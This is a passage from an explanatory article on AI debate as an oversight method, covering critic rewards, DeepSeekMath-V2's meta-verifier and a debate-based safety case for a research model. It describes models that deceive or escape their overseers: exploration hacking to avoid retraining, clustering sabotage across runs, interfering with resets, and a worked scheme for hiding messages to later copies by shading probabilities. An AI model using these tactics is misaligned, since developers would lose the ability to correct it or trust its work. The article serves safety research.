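The proposer could keep improving because training compares its attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts 10 percent of right solutions and 2 percent of wrong ones, a right solution is still more likely to be accepted. But the margin, c + p − 1, is then only 0.08, so the training signal is weak, and it would favor wrong solutions if honest work took slightly more effort. The critic also can't be used to check answers after training. That matters little if users see only the proposer's answer, as Irving and colleagues intended, but doubly-efficient debate needs an opponent whose failure to object is evidence that a claim is correct.

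The ranking is tentative because Wells and Velja trained each version only once and spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the comparison without a critic. The critic's behaviour is easier to interpret, because the rules rewarded it for every rejection, deserved or not, and always let it speak last. Wells and Velja suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is false, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't yet know whether these changes would work or merely lead to subtler tricks.

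### Checking the critic's objections

A penalty for false objections needs someone to recognise them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, gave this task to a second model while training a system to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Their first model, the verifier, lists the flaws in a proof and gives it a score: 1 if the proof is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it has a fatal one. If experts gave the proof a score of s and the verifier gives it s′, the verifier's reward is

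**1 − |s′ − s|**

This rewards the verifier for the right score even if it invented every flaw on its list. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward is now the amount above multiplied by the meta-verifier's mark for the criticism, so the verifier loses its reward if it invents a flaw, even when the score is right. The average mark rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier gave those marks, so part of the rise could come from the verifier learning to write criticism that the meta-verifier marks highly, whether or not it is accurate.

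The model that writes the proofs must also assess its own work. Before this training, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found errors. Shao and colleagues gave the proof 76 percent of the weight in the reward and the self-assessment 24 percent. If the assessment is otherwise sound, the rewards are:

| Verifier's view of the proof | The model's own assessment | Reward |
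|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 1.00 |
| Complete | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Complete | 0 |

Once the model has written a proof that could only be complete or fatally flawed, its best strategy is to call the proof complete only if it thinks the verifier is more likely than not to agree. The model is rewarded for admitting an error, which would lose an ordinary debate, and it can get a higher reward by repairing the flaw before it submits the proof.

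The meta-verifier also let Shao and colleagues drop human scoring in the last two rounds of training. The verifier checked each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on every flaw it reported. A proof counted as complete only if no reported flaw was upheld. If too few of the harshest reviews were upheld to determine a score, the proof was discarded or sent to an expert. Experts who checked these automatic scores mostly agreed with them. With many attempts and repeated checking, the finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

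The same model learned both to write proofs and to verify them, so this did not test a weak judge. The verifier earned nothing extra for rejecting a proof, so it was not an opponent either. The approach works because confirming a stated flaw is easier than finding one, just as the judge in cross-examination has to check only the step that Bob points to. It also depended at the start on experts who could score proofs and tell real flaws from invented ones. To train critics of research plans in the same way, a developer would need people who can score the plans and recognize real flaws in them.

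## What would have to be true for debate to make an AI system safe?

A powerful system that gives better answers to mathematics problems could still do serious harm. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show to claim that a system trained with debate won't. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, is only a sketch, and the researchers leave blank any step for which they have no evidence.

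In their example, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman model for research on AI itself. One copy advises the developers and can't run any code. Another works in an offline data centre, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, on questions that would take a person one to two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre. The model might sabotage the research, for instance by faking results, so the company trains it with prover-estimator debate. The argument that this makes the model safe rests on four claims:

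1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. Near the equilibrium, the system answers only a small fraction of questions wrongly.
3. Continued training keeps this fraction small while the system is in use.
4. Errors this rare cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, so an innocent mistake counts against the system as much as a lie does. Honesty is the better strategy when (c + p − 1)(w + l) > k_h − k_d. This condition is relevant mainly to the second claim, because it describes which strategy the rewards favour. A developer must also show that training produces a model that uses this strategy and that the model continues to use it.

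### Has training found the best strategies?

The first claim has three parts. Debaters of a realistic size must be able to play near the equilibrium, training must have converged, and the resulting debaters must actually play near that equilibrium.

A theorem could establish the first part, and the one for prover-estimator debate partly does. The second is easy to check, because developers can see when further training stops improving the debaters' rewards. There is much less evidence for the third. Buhl and colleagues cite a result that computers can quickly find the equilibrium of a Stackelberg game whose strategies fit in a table. But nobody could list every possible argument in a table, and language models learn by small adjustments that each improve on the last, so they can get stuck at a strategy that no small change would improve, even when a very different one would do better. A model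 may also know something from seeing many examples but be unable to turn it into an argument.

Buhl and colleagues worry most about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. A model might do this if it has goals of its own and understands that training could change them. Buhl and colleagues admit that they rank this above the other possible failures mostly on a hunch.

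Exploration hacking would defeat the argument because training can only reinforce what a model tries. Suppose Bob knows how to expose 90 percent of Alice's false claims but uses only weaker arguments that expose 20 percent. With c = 0.95 and w = l = 1, the left side of the incentive condition is 0.3 instead of 1.7. If making an honest case reduces Alice's reward by 0.5 more than making a false one, she learns to lie. Both debaters' rewards still level off, as they would at a real equilibrium.

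Competition should discourage Bob from holding back his best arguments, since he would win more often by using them, but only if he wants to win. If both debaters are copies of a model that wants to avoid being changed, they have the same reason to hold back.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) take an economic approach to the same difficulty in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. They design rewards for AI agents whose preferences and abilities are both unknown, and assume that an agent can conceal an ability but can't fake one. A strong performance therefore proves ability, while a weak one may mean that the agent can't do better or that it won't. They also derive conditions under which a designer can discipline several agents by asking each one what it believes about the others.

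Buhl and colleagues want developers to obtain an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up much reward. This is a more precise goal than proving that a model isn't scheming, which is hard even to define. They don't yet know how to get such a guarantee, but they suggest several approaches:

- Keep Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back.
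- Take many samples from a trusted model and keep the best, to estimate how much reward extra effort should bring.
- Train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Study the model's internal workings for signs that some extra training data would have an unusually large effect.
- Build models that hold back on purpose, and find out which training methods overcome it.

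A weakness of the first test is that a Bob who is also holding back may not improve with further training. The second gives only a minimum, since a much stronger model might have strategies that the trusted one would never find. All of these approaches also depend on a sound reward, because if the judge rewards convincing lies, better exploration will find more of them.

### Would even a complete debate reach the truth?

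People may be unable to tell which of the system's answers are right, so the developer can't support the second claim just by marking them. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with an imaginary procedure that writes out every argument and counterargument and has a simulated person judge every branch. Running this procedure would take far too much computation. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as the procedure would, and that the procedure's answers are mostly true.

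Obfuscated arguments are the main threat to the first part, and prover-estimator debate helps against them only when honest arguments are stable. The researchers do not provide evidence that the questions a company would ask have stable arguments.

Even the full procedure could reach false conclusions. Alice might use a word in different senses in different subclaims, as the liar did with "displacement" in the iceberg debate. Each simulated judge sees only a question at the end of one branch, where the word's meaning may be clear, so nobody notices the switch. Cross-examination can expose such inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate doesn't penalise it. Buhl and colleagues hope that a future protocol can combine the two.

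### When people make the same mistake

The procedure also relies on people answering the final questions correctly. Random mistakes do limited damage, since a majority vote among enough people evens them out.

Voting doesn't help with *systematic errors*, which most people make in the same direction. If each person has a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority of 101 people is right about 2 percent of the time. Training on their verdicts teaches the model to give the wrong answer, and more training reinforces it. Training might even teach a model that can work out the right answer not to give it, because people don't accept it.

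Such errors could matter even if they were rare overall, because the debaters choose which questions people see. If people systematically misjudge 1 percent of simple questions, an argument that rests on 1,000 of them will contain about ten that people get wrong. A debater who can predict these mistakes can steer the debate towards one of them. The developer therefore needs to know how often people are wrong about the questions skilled debaters choose, which may be much more often than in an ordinary test.

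Trial debates could help measure this. In mathematics, researchers can compare people's verdicts with known answers. In other subjects they can at least look for known biases, such as the confirmation bias in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues. Neither method would reveal a bias that nobody has thought of and that doesn't appear in mathematics. It is also unclear how low the error rate has to be.

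Buhl, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues suggest two kinds of remedy. One is to improve the judging, with better tools and better choices about which people to ask and how many. The example setting already leaves out questions involving value judgements, since people are probably less prone to moral and emotional bias when they judge AI research. The other is to change the protocol so that debaters can block questions that people are likely to get wrong. The honest debater could then take the argument through questions that people answer reliably.

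If Alice can block any question, she can block the one that would expose her. If she has to convince a person that the question is misleading, the same bias may affect that person's decision. Limiting the number of blocks would reduce the first problem, but an honest debater might then run out of blocks on a subject where people are often wrong.

In practice, a model that imitates human judges would judge most debates in training, which adds another possible source of error. The judge model could deliberately misrepresent people's judgement to help the model being trained. This is easier to rule out than deception by the debaters, because the judge model doesn't have to be superhuman. The developer could use one that tests show is too weak to plan such a deception.

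### Why no single error can be disastrous

A model that was honest in training may behave differently in use, either because it gets unfamiliar questions or because it was only pretending to be honest. The third claim therefore relies on training continuing while the model is in use. The developer keeps using debate to assess every answer and action, and retrains the model at regular intervals. The model then gains little by behaving well at first and badly later, because the later behavior is also assessed and used in training.

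This only works if the company can afford the mistakes the model makes before the next round of retraining. Buhl and colleagues take the idea of a *low-stakes* setting from Paul Christiano. Let r be the most that any single decision can cost, k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and ε the fraction of wrong answers that debate training leaves. After T decisions, the total loss compared with a perfectly aligned system is at most a constant multiple of

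**rk√T + rεT**

Dividing by T gives the average loss per decision, rk/√T + rε. The first term is the loss from adapting to new circumstances, and it shrinks as the model makes more decisions. The second term stays the same however long training continues. If the worst possible decision wastes a day of research and ε is 1 percent, the second term is about a hundredth of a day per decision. If the worst possible decision lets the model escape from the company's control, a single error can let it escape before retraining can correct the problem.

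The fourth claim is that the example setting is low-stakes. Debate training doesn't show which errors remain, and a scheming model might save its errors for cases where the judge would miss them. The sketch therefore assumes that every remaining error is as harmful as it could be. It argues that successful sabotage would take more bad actions than the model could fit into one run.

Suppose the model takes 1,000 actions in a run, 1 percent of them are bad on average, and sabotage requires 30 bad ones. If errors occur independently, the chance of 30 or more in one run is about one in five million. But the model could have the same average error rate if it took 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others. The developer therefore needs evidence that errors don't cluster, as well as a low average error rate. Retraining during a run would break up a cluster only if debate detected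 the errors, and the concern here is errors that debate misses.

The company also trains a separate version of the model to assess the finished paper, holds several debates about whether the paper contains false claims, and uses the paper only if it passes them all. If a false paper has a 10 percent chance of passing each debate, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing five, provided the debates fail independently. If people share a bias that makes the paper look sound, it may always pass all five. The extra debates also lower completeness, since a sound paper has to pass every one.

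Resetting the data centre is meant to stop the model from spreading sabotage over several runs. Buhl and colleagues list ways this could fail. The model might interfere with the reset, or copies of it might coordinate without communicating because they reason alike. Continued training could also make the model more capable, so it needs fewer bad actions to do the same damage.

They have two ideas for higher stakes. The developer could hold debates about actions the model is considering before it takes any of them. Developers might also be able to find situations in which a model behaves badly and train on them in advance. With either idea, a single error may still be unacceptable. They see a more immediate use for the safety case with early systems under tight restrictions, which could do the alignment research needed for more dangerous ones.

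### Correct verdicts that leave room for other aims

Even if all four claims hold and the system's answers are nearly always correct, the system still chooses how to support them. For example, a company might ask its research model whether a new training method works better than the old one. The correct answer is yes, and the model's paper gives ten true reasons, but it doesn't mention that a third method works better still and is easier to monitor. A debate about whether the paper contains false claims would turn up none, and the company adopts the method the model prefers.

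Holland and colleagues describe this as a gap between honesty about a claim and the safety of the whole exchange. The debater's task objective is what the protocol rewards, such as winning the debate, and its latent objective is anything else it wants to achieve through what it says. If many strategies win equally often, the debater can choose the one that best serves its latent objective without giving up any reward. Theorems about debate usually show that honesty is a winning strategy, but not how many other strategies win or what else they accomplish.

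Their worked example is the shading of probabilities in doubly-efficient debate. Suppose a debate has a million steps, each with an even chance of "yes". To pass on a secret yes-or-no message, Alice states the chance of "yes" as 50.1 percent at every step for one message and 49.9 percent for the other. A single step reveals about three millionths of a bit. But over the whole debate she produces around 501,000 or 499,000 "yes" results, and a reader who knows the code can tell which message she sent about 98 percent of the time. If the computation is as insensitive to small errors as an average is (K = 1), her shading changes the probability of the final result by less than 0.1 percentage points.

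The information sent per step grows with the square of the bias, so a debater that can double its bias without losing sends four times as much. A hidden channel like this could also undermine the fourth claim, because resetting the data centre no longer keeps the runs separate if a paper can carry a message that a later copy of the model will read.

Holland and colleagues propose that Bob also look for persistent bias across recent steps, so that a debater who keeps deviating from human judgement has less influence on the result. But this remedy addresses only shaded probabilities. It wouldn't help with the paper that leaves out the third method, because nothing in that paper is false.

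Buhl and colleagues recognise a similar problem in their own setting, where debate might miss statements that are true but subtly misleading. Debating the model's individual actions while it prepares the paper would help somewhat, since a person might object to the decision not to report a comparison. They think catching harm that builds up from individually harmless choices may require other methods.

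### Could anyone actually do this?

Buhl and colleagues say that their argument is not very strong with current techniques, though they expect better techniques to be possible. In August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that superhuman AI could destroy humanity. According to *Transcript*, gustaf's (2026) written version of the debate, Yudkowsky began by saying that aligning superintelligent AI is probably beyond current human institutions and anything close to them. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed. Irving was by then chief scientist at Resolution, a research organisation that he describes as working on a portfolio of bets for making superintelligence safe.

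Yudkowsky posed a more specific challenge in an online discussion about using AI for alignment research. He asked for a simple principle that would justify trusting what an AI reports about alignment, rather than a large diagram with so many parts that the mistake is hard to spot. The underlying problem is "garbage in, garbage out", since the people rating alignment research may be unable to tell good work from bad. The safety case is open to his objection about diagrams because it is a diagram of linked claims, some of them without evidence.

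Supporters of debate can answer that it rests on the simple principle of setting up a game that the honest player wins. Nobody has to make the model want to find the truth. The theorems assume that the players are capable enough and want to win, and they don't depend on what else the players want. But a model that holds back during training isn't trying to win, and even when the model does try to win, reinforcement learning may not reach the equilibrium. Systematic human error also changes which player wins. Showing that a particular training run satisfies the principle is therefore not simple.

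The two positions also concern different systems. The safety case covers a slightly superhuman model and assumes that this model is not capable enough to manipulate its own training by planning around how its weights will change. Someone could accept the whole argument for that model and still agree with Yudkowsky about superintelligence. For the safety case to help with stronger systems, the research it protects would have to solve the problems the safety case leaves open before a company deploys a model to which the argument no longer applies.

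Some of the argument's requirements depend more on institutions than on research. The company has to keep the data centre offline, reset it after every run, continue retraining and discard papers that fail a check, even when a competitor skips these steps. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the company commit to regular external verification that it follows the protocol.
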